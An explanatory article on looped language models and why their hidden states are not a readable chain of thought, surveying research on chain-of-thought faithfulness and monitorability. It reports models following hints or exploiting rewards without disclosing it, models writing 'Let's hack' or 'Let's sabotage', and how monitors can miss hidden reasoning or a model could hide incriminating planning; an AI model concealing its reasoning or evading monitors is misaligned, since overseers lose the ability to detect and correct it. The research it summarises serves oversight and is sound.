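# Why a model's looped hidden states are not a readable chain of thought, and what goes wrong when they are described as verified reasoning

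## How a looped language model computes, and how it differs from written reasoning

A looped language model applies the same block of layers several times before it produces each piece of text. Researchers also call the design a recurrent-depth model or a looped transformer (a transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models). The idea goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018. It became prominent again in 2025 and 2026, when several groups released looped models with billions of parameters, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Looping lets a small model do as much computation as a larger one.

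A looped model does its extra computation in lists of numbers called hidden states, and it produces no text until the looping ends. Most reasoning models instead write intermediate steps in ordinary language before the answer. That text is the model's chain of thought, and developers can read it. Because a looped model also works in steps, some researchers describe those steps as a chain of thought too. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, write that the hidden states form a "latent chain of thought", and Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, use the phrase for a family of designs. How far the comparison holds depends on what the steps contain and whether anyone can read them.

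### One token through an ordinary model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses arithmetic questions like "what is (9 + 8) * 2?" as test material. Given such a question, the model first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. From then on it holds one such list for each token position, called that position's hidden state. In Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, a hidden state has 5,280 entries.

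The hidden states pass upward through a stack of layers, each with two parts. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions, so the state at the last position can reflect the 9, the 8 and the 2. A feed-forward network then transforms each position's state separately. In the usual design, a layer adds its result to the state it receives, so if h goes in and the layer computes f(h), then h + f(h) comes out. After the last layer, the output layer multiplies the hidden state by a large matrix to give one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. The model draws a token from those probabilities ("34", if the computation is correct), adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

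In this procedure, the model doesn't have to write the intermediate result, 17. But it then has to compute 34 from the digits in a single pass through its layers, and an ordinary model has a fixed number of layers. A chain of thought relaxes that limit. If the model first writes "9 + 8 = 17", the 17 becomes part of its input, and the next pass starts with the sum already done.

In a standard model, only the sampled token returns to the bottom of the stack, as Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*. Later positions can use cached information from earlier hidden states through attention, but what layer 20 produced is available only to layers above it. Written reasoning matters because an intermediate result has to become a token to go through the whole stack again. A token can hold about 15 bits, according to the survey by Zhu, Peng and colleagues, while a hidden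 state of 2,560 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold about 40,960. A model may use only a fraction of the hidden state's capacity, but the gap is large enough to explain why designers look for ways to pass information back without turning it into tokens.

### Running the layers again

A looped model sends the hidden state back through the layers without turning it into a token first. Write M for a stack of L layers and T for the number of loops. The whole model is then

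F(T) = output layer ∘ M ∘ M ∘ … ∘ M ∘ embedding,

where M appears T times and the circles mean that the operation on the right comes first. With T = 1 the formula describes an ordinary model. The effective depth, meaning the number of layers a hidden state passes through on the way to the output, is L × T. Ouro-2.6B, a looped model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and by default runs them four times, which gives an effective depth of 48 × 4 = 192. It stores weights for only 48.

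A looped model reuses the same weights on each pass, but applies them to different inputs. Sebastian Raschka, an author of technical books on language models, illustrates this with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a model that runs 22 layers twice. The 23rd layer application uses the weights of layer 1, but its input is the output of layer 22, so its result is different. For the same reason, each pass needs its own entries in the attention cache. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), by the model's developers at Boss Zhipin's Nanbeige LLM Lab, reports that sharing one cache between the passes halved its size but lost part of the performance gain. The developers stopped at two passes because further ones added little, slowed training considerably and made it less stable.

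Looping saves weights but not computation, and a looped model performs differently from an unlooped model that applies the same number of layers. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), discusses an experiment by Saunshi and colleagues that compared a model running 12 layers twice with a model running 24 distinct layers once. Both were trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model scored higher on mathematical word problems (34.3 against 29.3) but did worse at predicting ordinary text (a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40, where lower is better). With fewer distinct layers and more loops, at the same total of 24 layer applications, the mathematical advantage shrank or reversed. A 4-layer block run six times scored 4.5 points below the unlooped model.

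Ouro's training applies the output layer after every loop and rewards a good prediction of the next token each time, so Ouro has four predictions for each position, one per loop. A small component called the exit gate selects among them. After each loop, it assigns a probability of stopping there, and the model returns the prediction from the first loop at which the accumulated probability reaches a threshold. If the gate gives 0.3 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the accumulated probability is 1 − (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.65, and a threshold of 0.6 selects the second loop's prediction. In principle, this saves computation on easy tokens, but Le and colleagues note that the released code runs the remaining loops anyway, so the threshold only determines which prediction is returned.

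Each of those four predictions is a guess at the next token, not a step in an argument. If a model trained like Ouro is asked for (9 + 8) * 2 with no working, its training favors moving toward "34" in every loop and does not particularly favor showing "17" in the second. Le and colleagues describe a method called RELAY that uses annotated solutions to train successive loops to predict successive reasoning steps, but Ouro's training objective does not include this.

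### Loops that receive the prompt once, and loops that receive it again

In Ouro and Nanbeige4.2-3B, the embedded prompt enters only at the start of the first loop. Later loops work only with the hidden states that earlier loops have transformed, so those states must retain any information from the prompt that the later loops use.

Huginn, the model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025), has a prelude of two layers, a core of four and a coda of two. The prelude runs once and turns the prompt into an embedded form, e. The core starts from a state of random numbers, s₀, and repeatedly computes a new state, sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), where R stands for the core. In each loop, the model joins e to the current state, which doubles its length, and a learned matrix compresses the result back to 5,280 numbers before the four layers process it. When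 the loops end, the coda converts the final state into probabilities for the next token.

The loop feeds e in again by analogy with gradient descent, the standard method of finding a minimum by small repeated steps. Each of those steps has to use the data, because otherwise the end point would depend only on the starting point. Geiping and colleagues followed earlier work on recurrent networks, which had found that repeating the input and starting from a random state helps the loop settle into the same final state wherever it starts.

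For a model that loops only some of its layers, the effective depth is the number of layers that run once plus T times the number that repeat. Huginn has eight stored layers, four of which repeat, so its effective depth at 32 loops is 4 + 32 × 4 = 132. Its developers trained it with a random number of loops for each batch, about 32 on average, so whoever runs the model can choose how many loops to use. More loops help up to a point. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a short text, Le and colleagues report that Huginn's accuracy is 58.5% with 8 loops, 64.7% with 16 and 65.2% with 32.

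Training scores Huginn only on the prediction it makes after the final loop. Unlike Ouro's intermediate states, Huginn's were never trained to produce a sensible word, so they are probably harder to interpret.

### Three places to put recurrence

Writers on latent reasoning often group looped models with other designs that reuse hidden states. These designs differ in where they send the hidden state next, which determines what someone reading only the text will miss.

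In models that loop in depth, such as Ouro, Huginn and Nanbeige4.2-3B, the hidden state stays at one token position while it passes through the same layers several times. The model still produces a token at every position, so the hidden computation happens between one token and the next.

A latent-token model uses a hidden state as input at the next position, where a token would normally go. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known example, Coconut, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. They trained it by gradually replacing written reasoning steps with hidden ones. After a marker opens latent mode, Coconut uses its last hidden state directly as the next input, in place of a token's embedding. It repeats this several times, then closes latent mode and writes text again. The positions in between contain no words. Hao and colleagues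 leave the next-token probabilities undefined there because the states are not meant to map back to language, though a researcher can still apply the output layer to them and inspect the result. Le and colleagues treat this mechanism as separate from looping because adding positions does not by itself repeat any layers within a position.

The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang, Cai and colleagues passes the hidden state along with the text. The model samples a token as usual, then fuses the token's embedding with the previous position's final hidden state to form the next input. The token determines how much of each entry in the transformed hidden state gets through. A variant, *Attention Latent Feedback* (November 2026), also makes the outputs of individual parts of the previous position's layers available to the next token's computation. Both designs still produce a token at every step,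 but the text is no longer the only thing fed back into the model. The feedback passes more information between tokens without lengthening the chain of computation, since generating n tokens through L layers takes a chain of roughly n × L layer applications with or without it.

A model could also combine these designs by looping its layers and feeding its final state forward. Because the term "latent reasoning" covers all of these designs, a general claim about it may rest on evidence from a model that works quite differently. Results from Coconut, for example, can't be applied to Ouro without an argument for why they should hold there.

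### A looped model can still write its reasoning

A looped model can still write a chain of thought. Looping adds computation before each written token, and those tokens can be reasoning. Geiping and colleagues describe looping as "not at odds" with longer written reasoning and propose it as a further way to improve a model, alongside writing more and adding parameters. The makers of Nanbeige4.2-3B trained it to answer both with and without written thinking. Ouro has "Thinking" versions that write out their steps. Raschka makes the same point in discussing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which, according to an unconfirmed press report, uses looping.

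The looped models people use also write chains of thought, so it is misleading to contrast reasoning in text with reasoning in loops. When Ouro-2.6B writes a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens, it performs 192,000 layer applications, or 192 for each readable token. An ordinary model with 48 layers would perform 48 per token. The looped model can do more computation between written tokens, and it may be able to skip a step such as "9 + 8 = 17" that a shallower model would have to write down. But an ordinary model with 192 distinct layers would also perform 192 layer applications per token. The architectural difference that matters is the amount of computation between readable tokens, and looping is one of several ways to increase it.

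### Reading a hidden state with the logit lens

The logit lens, a technique from 2020, is the simplest attempt to see what happens inside a gap. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the model, applies the model's output layer to it and lists the tokens with the highest scores (the scores are called logits). *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the model's prediction at that layer, on the assumption that later layers add nothing.

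*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) states that assumption precisely. Each layer adds to the state, so the model's output depends on the current state, h, plus the sum of everything the later layers will add. The logit lens sets that sum to zero. In a looped model, the later layers include all the remaining loops, so an early readout leaves out most of the computation.

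A toy model shows what can go wrong. Its hidden state is three numbers, (a, b, c). The output layer scores only two words, giving "yes" the score a and "no" the score b. The model starts from (2, 1, 0), and each loop changes (a, b, c) into (a, b + c, c + 5).

| Loops completed | State (a, b, c) | Score of "yes" | Score of "no" | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | (2, 1, 5) | 2 | 1 | yes |
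| 2 | (2, 6, 10) | 2 | 6 | no |

The first loop made the decisive change by raising c from 0 to 5, which the second loop then added to the score of "no". The readout does not depend on c, so it is the same before and after the first loop, with "yes" at 73% both times. Someone who printed the readouts as a transcript would get "yes, yes, no", and would naturally conclude that nothing happened in the first loop and that the second loop alone changed the answer. If c is set back to 0 after the first loop, the readout at that point stays the same, but the second loop now leads to (2, 1, 5) and the final answer becomes "yes".

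Each readout in the table correctly shows what the model would answer if it stopped at that loop, but it is a mistake to treat the list as an account of how the model reached its answer. Training the model to predict well after every loop, as Ouro's developers did, would not remove this problem, because a hidden state that gives a good early prediction can also contain a number that will later change that prediction.

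The toy example shows only that this is possible, since real hidden states have thousands of entries and real layers do not follow a one-line rule. But real models do have a counterpart to c. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) studied the 5% of directions in the hidden state that have the weakest effect on the output scores. The logit lens largely misses whatever lies there. They gave models a string of random tokens followed by the same string again, which a model normally copies almost perfectly. When they swapped this part of the state between different strings, over four consecutive layers at a time, Qwen3-8B's copying accuracy fell by up to 95%. Swapping directions with a stronger effect on the scores left copying largely intact, even though the researchers had matched the two swaps to do equal damage to general text prediction. The effect was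 smaller in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both are ordinary models without loops, so the experiment establishes that a component with little direct influence on the readout can determine what a model does later, but not how often this happens in looped models.

The logit lens can also produce nonsense when the state does contain information. Lu and colleagues compared it on Huginn with a second readout, the coda lens, which sends the state through Huginn's two final layers before the output layer. In one case, they applied both lenses to the same state from the fourth layer of the core while the model worked on an arithmetic question. The coda lens gave the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2, while the logit lens gave tokens that included "unity", "friendships" and "impulse". At the first layer of the core the pattern was reversed, and the logit lens gave mostly digits while the coda lens gave words such as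 "answer" and "clarification". Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer is unusual because its output has to work as input to both the next loop and the coda.

Similar problems occur in ordinary models. Belrose and colleagues found that for two of them, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often returned the input token rather than a plausible continuation in more than half the layers. Their tuned lens learns a correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible, which makes the readouts better forecasts of the output. In the toy example, it would move the first readout toward "no", the model's final answer, but a reader would still not learn about c.

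### Legible, faithful and monitorable

Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability are distinct properties, and any one can hold while another fails, but they tend to be confused in arguments about hidden reasoning. A record of a model's work is legible if people can read it and agree on what it means. It is faithful if it accurately describes the computation that produced the answer. A model is monitorable for a given behavior if a monitor can detect that behavior from the evidence available to it. Verification is separate from all three and requires a check that would have exposed an error.

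The complete list of states in the toy example is faithful because it is the computation. The same kind of list for a model with 192 layer applications and thousands of numbers in each state would be just as faithful, but nobody could read it.

Written reasoning, by contrast, can be legible without being a faithful account of where the answer came from. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) run each question with and without the correct answer in the prompt, presented as the user's guess. If the model succeeds more often with the guess, some of its successes must be due to the guess. Suppose that in one of those successes the chain of thought derives the answer from first principles and never mentions the guess. A monitor that has only this text will miss the model's reliance on the guess, while a researcher who can compare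 the two sets of runs will find it. Monitorability therefore depends on who is watching and what evidence they have, not only on the model.

People can also monitor a model using hidden states that nobody can read. Kuleshova and colleagues then built DarkLens, a detector for answers that the supplied documents do not support. One of its two inputs is the share of the hidden state's length that lies in the nearly invisible directions, which tends to be larger when the model is drawing on the documents. The other is how strongly the feed-forward networks, which store much of the model's knowledge, shift the predicted words. No one could reconstruct the model's reasoning from these two numbers. On a question-answering test, the detector still beat every alternative the researchers tried, for all three models. On a news summarization test, it came first for two of the three, but simpler measures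 of the model's uncertainty did better for the third.

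## How far written reasoning can be trusted as a record

How much people lose when a model reasons in hidden states depends on how good a record its written reasoning would have been. Researchers have tested written reasoning mostly by adding something to a prompt that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the model mentions it in its chain of thought. Models often leave it out. On harder tasks, though, a model may need to write down intermediate results to reach the answer, and a monitor can read those.

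### Models that follow a hint without mentioning it

Turpin and colleagues ran an early and influential test of written reasoning in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, in which the researchers reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter. When it was wrong, they still wrote detailed arguments for it, without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

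Two years later, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including an expert's opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata and an answer supposedly obtained without authorization. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so lack of space alone doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

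The widely quoted 25% and 39% figures don't carry over to other models. Young used the same six categories of hint on 12 models with downloadable weights and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In these cases, acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its earlier 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment.

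The measured rate at which models acknowledge hints depends heavily on the judge. For hints that cited an expert, a judge model that checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint found acknowledgment in 53.9% of cases, while a procedure that first searched for telltale phrases found it in 97.3%. The phrase search counts it as an acknowledgment when a model repeats that a professor favors option B but then argues for B on other grounds. Any single percentage therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, hint and judge.

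Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that these tests count incomplete accounts as unfaithful, since any short text leaves out most of what a model computes. They sampled repeatedly from three small models and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 hint-following answers would mention the hint. For a hint from a professor, the chance was about 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. For hints in metadata or visual markings, extra samples made little difference. Even the 90% figure offers limited reassurance to someone who reads one chain of thought per answer, because 16 samples would include at least one mention about 90% of the time if each had only an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint.

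Zaman and Srivastava's stronger evidence comes from separating the part of the hint's effect that passes through the written reasoning from the part that acts on the answer directly. Some of the effect passed through the text even when the model never mentioned the hint. For example, a model nudged toward B might write down only the facts that favor B, and those facts then lead it to B. The text is part of how the model reached its answer, but it doesn't show why the model chose those facts.

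Models can also depart from the steps they have written. Barez and colleagues cite a model that miscalculated the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then later used the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. Some computation outside the text must have produced the correction.

### Why a model may need to write its reasoning down

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) nevertheless argue for monitoring written reasoning. An ordinary transformer can return a result to its first layer only by writing it as a token, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text at some point. Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as the model's working memory.

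This establishes that the text contains information the model uses, but not that people can understand it. A model could in principle use tokens with meanings that people don't share. Korbak and colleagues expect current models to write much as people do, because the models learned from human text, but say further training could weaken this tendency. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does not specifically reward readable reasoning. Training the chain of thought to look acceptable could make it a less faithful account of how the model reaches its decisions.

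Korbak and colleagues' second reason is that models tend to think aloud even when they don't have to. Models that cheat on a task or sabotage it have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning. A monitor can use this habit, but it is a weaker basis for safety than necessity, since a model could lose the habit and still do the task. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far is due to habit and how much to necessity.

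The argument from necessity also doesn't cover harmful actions that need little planning. A model probably needs extended planning to steal its own weights unnoticed, but it may need very little for other dangerous actions, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks. Even when a task is hard, a model could write out the harmless part and do the incriminating part in its hidden states.

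Looping affects the first argument because it increases a model's opaque serial depth, which is the longest chain of dependent computation the model can perform without an intermediate step that people can read. As that depth increases, the model needs to write out its reasoning for fewer tasks. Korbak and colleagues cite Huginn and Coconut as examples of research that could remove the need to put reasoning into words.

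Korbak and colleagues ask developers to build standard evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents that accompany a model's release), and consider those results when making decisions about training and deployment. If monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. A developer might also reconsider a new architecture that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and explain the decision in the system card if it deploys the model. Korbak and colleagues accept that a small loss of monitorability could be worth a large gain in alignment. They make no recommendation on showing chains of thought to users, because publicity could push developers to train the reasoning to look safe.

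### Hints that take work to use

In 2025 Emmons and colleagues tested whether models still hide their use of a hint when using it requires computation. According to Dhoot, who repeated the experiment in 2026, they gave Gemini models graduate-level science questions with no hint, a simple hint that gave an answer, or a complex hint that the model had to work out. One of Dhoot's complex hints numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the correct answer as (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3. Their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hinted answer is C.

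The Gemini models often followed simple hints without saying so. With complex hints, they chose the hinted answer about as often as they did with no hint, and when they used the hint, they worked through it in the chain of thought. Emmons and colleagues concluded that the earlier failures to disclose hints came from questions that didn't require reasoning. The model could choose the hinted answer immediately and write a justification afterward.

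Dhoot found the same pattern in 11 models from six families. Simple hints increased how often models followed a hint without disclosing it by 3 to 38 percentage points over the no-hint baseline, with the largest increase in GPT-5.5. For complex hints, the largest increase was 5 points. But as Dhoot notes, the test can't distinguish a model that is unable to use a complex hint in secret from one that is less inclined to do so.

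Dhoot also measured how much each model relied on written reasoning to decode a hint, by comparing its accuracy with a chain of thought to its accuracy when forced to answer immediately. Whether a model needed to write depended on the model as well as the task. Most of the models needed to write to multiply numbers of several digits, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not.

Even when models could decode a hint without writing, they usually mentioned it. In every combination of model and hint type, they left the hint unmentioned less than 30% of the time. This supports Korbak and colleagues' point about habit. It also supports their warning that training against a monitor could change the habit, since nothing in the task forced the models to mention the hint.

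### Reasoning that the model needs but that leaves out an influence

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, challenge the conclusion that a model's reasoning can be monitored if the model needs its chain of thought to reach an answer. Even then, the model may not need to write out every factor that affects the answer.

Their clearest example is a medical task in which Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses from details such as age, sex and laboratory values. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought, so it could not have chosen the answer first and justified it later. Then they removed one detail from the prompt and sampled at least a thousand new chains of thought. If the model is right 50% of the time with the detail and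 40% without it, at least a fifth of its correct answers must be due to the detail, since (50 − 40) / 50 = 0.2.

By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a record of a query about thyroxine treatment influenced at least 24%. The model's written reasoning almost never gave either one a role. The method can show that a factor must have influenced more answers than the written reasoning indicates, but it can't identify which answers were affected.

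Bürger and colleagues also tested when the detail influenced the answer. They took a chain of thought written without the detail, held it fixed up to the point where the model settled on an answer, and then added the detail to the prompt. The answer shifted by only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for thyroxine, so most of the influence must have come earlier, through changes in what the model wrote or computed before that point. Zaman and Srivastava found something similar with hints, but in this task the model could not do without the chain of thought.

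The finding limits the necessity argument but doesn't refute it. A patient's sex can slightly influence many reasoning steps without needing its own step, whereas decoding (X + D) mod 4 takes several consecutive steps devoted to the hint. Bürger and colleagues expect a factor to become detectable in the chain of thought once the model has to spend enough consecutive steps on it. If so, written reasoning is better evidence of a model's plans than of its biases. They tested only harmless influences, in models of up to 31 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how this applies to deliberate misbehavior in larger models.

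### Monitoring reasoning compared with monitoring actions

Hint experiments measure whether a model reports an influence, but a developer usually wants to know whether a monitor would catch bad behavior. In December 2025, OpenAI released a suite of 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, divide them by how the researchers establish the truth that the monitor has to find:

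- Intervention evaluations change something in the prompt, such as adding the user's opinion, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- Process evaluations use mathematics and physics problems that have only a few known solution methods, and ask whether the monitor can find one of these in the work behind a correct answer.
- Outcome-property evaluations look for something the researchers can establish from the result. If a model passes the tests on a coding task designed to be impossible, it presumably cheated, and the monitor should notice.

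The score multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it correctly leaves unflagged. A monitor that catches 90% of the positives and leaves 80% of the negatives unflagged scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, one that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. For interventions, Guan and colleagues adjust the share of positives caught, because they can estimate how often a hint mattered but can't identify which answers it affected.

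OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared monitors that saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or everything. Monitors with only the chain of thought did much better than those with only actions and answers, and monitors with everything generally did best. The advantage of seeing the reasoning held in almost every setting. It was smallest for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose chain of thought was the least monitorable of those tested and whose actions were relatively informative.

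Guan and colleagues describe the action-only result as a baseline for what monitors could achieve if models stopped reasoning in text. For a looped model that still writes a chain of thought, this baseline probably overstates how much worse monitors would do. It also leaves out monitors that read hidden states.

Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. At the same level of capability, a smaller model that wrote more was often easier to monitor than a larger one that wrote less, although the smaller model used more computation overall. OpenAI suggests that larger models may be harder to monitor because they do more computation per token and so can do more reasoning without writing it down. The same concern applies to looping, but the experiment varied model size, not the number of loops.

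The scores may still overstate how well monitors detect subtle influences. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan, 2026) compared the same nudge given as a casual aside and as an instruction to act on it and hide having done so. In two of four settings, monitors detected the casual version 41 to 46 percentage points less often, even though it still changed the models' behavior. An instruction to hide something may give a model more to reason about, which gives a monitor more to find. Realistic additions to the system prompt, of the kind a developer might use to reduce bias, lowered detection of the casual nudge to as little as 5% without removing its influence.

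### If written reasoning is unfaithful anyway, what is there to lose?

Even an incomplete written record can contain enough to catch a problem, so these failures don't show that hidden reasoning is just as good. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) finds that a chain of thought may contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, recommends treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning, not as the model's account of itself.

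Written reasoning can be an imperfect explanation and still give a monitor information that the final answers leave out. In Young's data, by an approximate keyword count, the 12 models referred to the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in their final answers in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero, so a reader who saw only its answers would have missed every mention.

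A model's dependence on its reasoning is not enough to make that reasoning a good record. A looped model depends on its hidden states as much as any model depends on its text. Written reasoning also lets people read some of what the model is using. If a model writes "9 + 8 = 17" and then doubles the 17, a reader can check the sum and see where an error would enter. If it computes the 17 in a loop, the same intermediate result may exist, but someone first has to find it and show that the model used it.

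Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside models), objects to placing too much weight on whether the written text helps cause the answer. People who want it to do so will regard a chain of thought as misleading if the model worked out its answer before writing anything. If they also treat text as the only basis for monitoring, they end up asking models to do all their reasoning in text. Some researchers have even advocated banning recurrent architectures.

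Potts argues that no model could meet this demand, because reading the prompt and producing each token of the reasoning both take a great deal of hidden computation. Researchers also lack a worked-out theory of how the text affects the answer, so they can't assume that a chain of thought influenced the answer just because it looks relevant. Potts would put more effort into tools for examining internal states, but doubts that the existing ones will be enough.

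The thyroid experiment supports Potts on the central point, because the model needed its text and a reader of that text would still have missed what influenced it. The amount of hidden computation may still matter, however. An ordinary model's text may leave out the influence of a patient's sex, and the text of a model with enough computation between tokens might also leave out a plan that an ordinary model would have had to write down.

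## What theory shows about loops and reasoning steps

One theoretical result on extra computation between written tokens shows that a looped model with suitable weights can reproduce a chain of thought token for token. A trained model may do something quite different, so the result doesn't show that its loops are a chain of thought.

### Reproducing a chain of thought without writing it

In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) consider an ordinary transformer that reads n tokens and then writes m tokens of reasoning, the last of which is its answer. They prove that some looped transformer reaches the same answer after m loops without writing the other m − 1 tokens. The looped model's repeated block contains the original model's layers plus a few more, and its hidden states are slightly longer than the original's.

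The proof assumes that the original model always picks its highest-scoring token, with no ties, and that all numbers have a fixed precision. The looped model also receives m blank tokens after the prompt, one for each token it must compute.

Suppose the original model is given "(9 + 8) * 2 =" and writes "17" and then "34". The looped model receives the same prompt followed by two blanks.

| Loops completed | Last prompt token | First blank | Second blank |
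|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | = | empty | empty |
| 1 | = | 17 | a meaningless value |
| 2 | = | 17 | 34 |

In each loop, the copied layers process every position. The extra layers then find the highest-scoring token and look up its embedding, steps that normally happen outside the stack. An attention step moves the embedding one position to the right, where the next loop can use it as input. The first loop therefore puts "17" in the first blank, and the second loop uses it to put "34" in the second.

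In loop t, a mask keeps every position before the t-th blank unchanged. Without the mask, the first loop would replace the prompt's embeddings with processed hidden states, and the copied layers would no longer get the kind of input they need. The blanks after the t-th fill with meaningless values, but later loops overwrite them. A standard looped transformer has no such mask, so Saunshi and colleagues add a loop counter to the hidden state and show that feed-forward layers can compute the mask by comparing the counter with the position.

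A "step" in this theorem is a single token. Writing "9 + 8 = 17" takes about five tokens, so the construction would need about five loops to reproduce that one line. Ouro runs four by default, and it adds no blanks to the prompt. The construction is also impractical because the network that picks the token has a width of about the square of the vocabulary size, or 2.5 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

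### One written token for several steps

Saunshi and colleagues hide the whole chain except the answer, while *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) hides only part of it. In the latter construction, a model with L loops performs L consecutive steps of a computation for each token it writes, so only every L-th step appears in the text.

The looped model simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The construction first converts the Turing machine into a machine whose memory is a set of queues. At each step, this machine takes a symbol from the front of each queue, adds one at the back and updates its internal state. The worked example has one queue of length seven, so each step uses the symbol added six steps earlier. With three loops per token, the model carries out steps 6, 7 and 8 and then writes the state for step 9,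 so the states for steps 7 and 8 never appear in the text. It then carries out steps 9, 10 and 11 and writes the state for step 12.

Each loop can read only what the same loop stored for earlier tokens. Zhou and Lu choose the queue lengths so that this always includes the symbol a step needs. For example, step 11 needs the symbol from step 5, and both steps happen in the third loop of their respective tokens.

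With more loops, the model writes less text but does the same total work. A computation of 12,000 steps takes 12,000 tokens with one loop and 4,000 with three. Zhou and Lu suggest that the length of a chain of thought may therefore be a poor guide to how much sequential computation a model has done. However, the written tokens in their result are machine states, not sentences, and their proof assumes that the model's cache already holds the input in the right form. They don't show that reading a prompt would fill the cache this way.

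Zhou and Lu also conjecture that a model may have trouble learning such a computation, but they ran no experiments on this. Next-token training compares the model's prediction with the next token in the text. If the text contains the states for steps 6, 9 and 12, training has targets for those states but none for 7 and 8. It still adjusts all three loops to make the state for step 9 more likely, but any hidden computation that produces that state meets the target. The missing targets also affect readability because, as with Ouro, nothing in the training favors hidden steps that resemble written ones.

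### Why "can simulate" doesn't mean "does"

Both proofs use hand-chosen weights. Training adjusts weights gradually, and a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't make it likely that training will find them. Saunshi and colleagues also prove that a looped model can imitate an ordinary deep transformer, layer by layer. So the same architecture can imitate a chain of thought or an ordinary stack of layers, and the theorems give no reason to expect one rather than the other.

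Saunshi and colleagues have some experimental support for their comparison. As they increased the number of loops, their models' accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the effective depth, and they liken this to the gains other researchers have found from longer chains of thought. But the same formula also fitted their models without loops, so the improvement may come from depth alone rather than from hidden reasoning steps.

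One loop doesn't have to correspond to one step, either. Suppose a model has to add 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6, keeping only the last digit. A written solution would probably go from left to right, with the running totals 4, 8, 9, 4, 3, 5 and 1. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a looped model with one layer can solve problems of this kind by combining neighbors in parallel:

| Loop | Partial results |
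|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 4, 8 |
| 2 | 9, 2 |
| 3 | 1 |

Three loops compute what would take seven written steps. Someone who found the 8 in the first loop might mistake it for the running total 3 + 1 + 4, but it is the sum 2 + 6.

Their trained models can't have done one addition per loop. One had a single layer, looped 12 times, and learned to add lists of up to 32 three-digit numbers from questions and answers alone. It got 99.6% of the 32-number sums right. Adding 32 numbers one at a time takes 31 additions, so at least some of the 12 loops must have combined several numbers at once, though we can't tell how from the accuracy alone.

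Even a model that did work through the steps one by one might not store them in a readable form. Both constructions store each hidden step in the same format as a written token, so people could read the steps, but the proofs don't depend on this choice. A looped model could store "17" as the embedding of "cat" and convert it back before using it. It would give the same answers, but the logit lens would show "cat".

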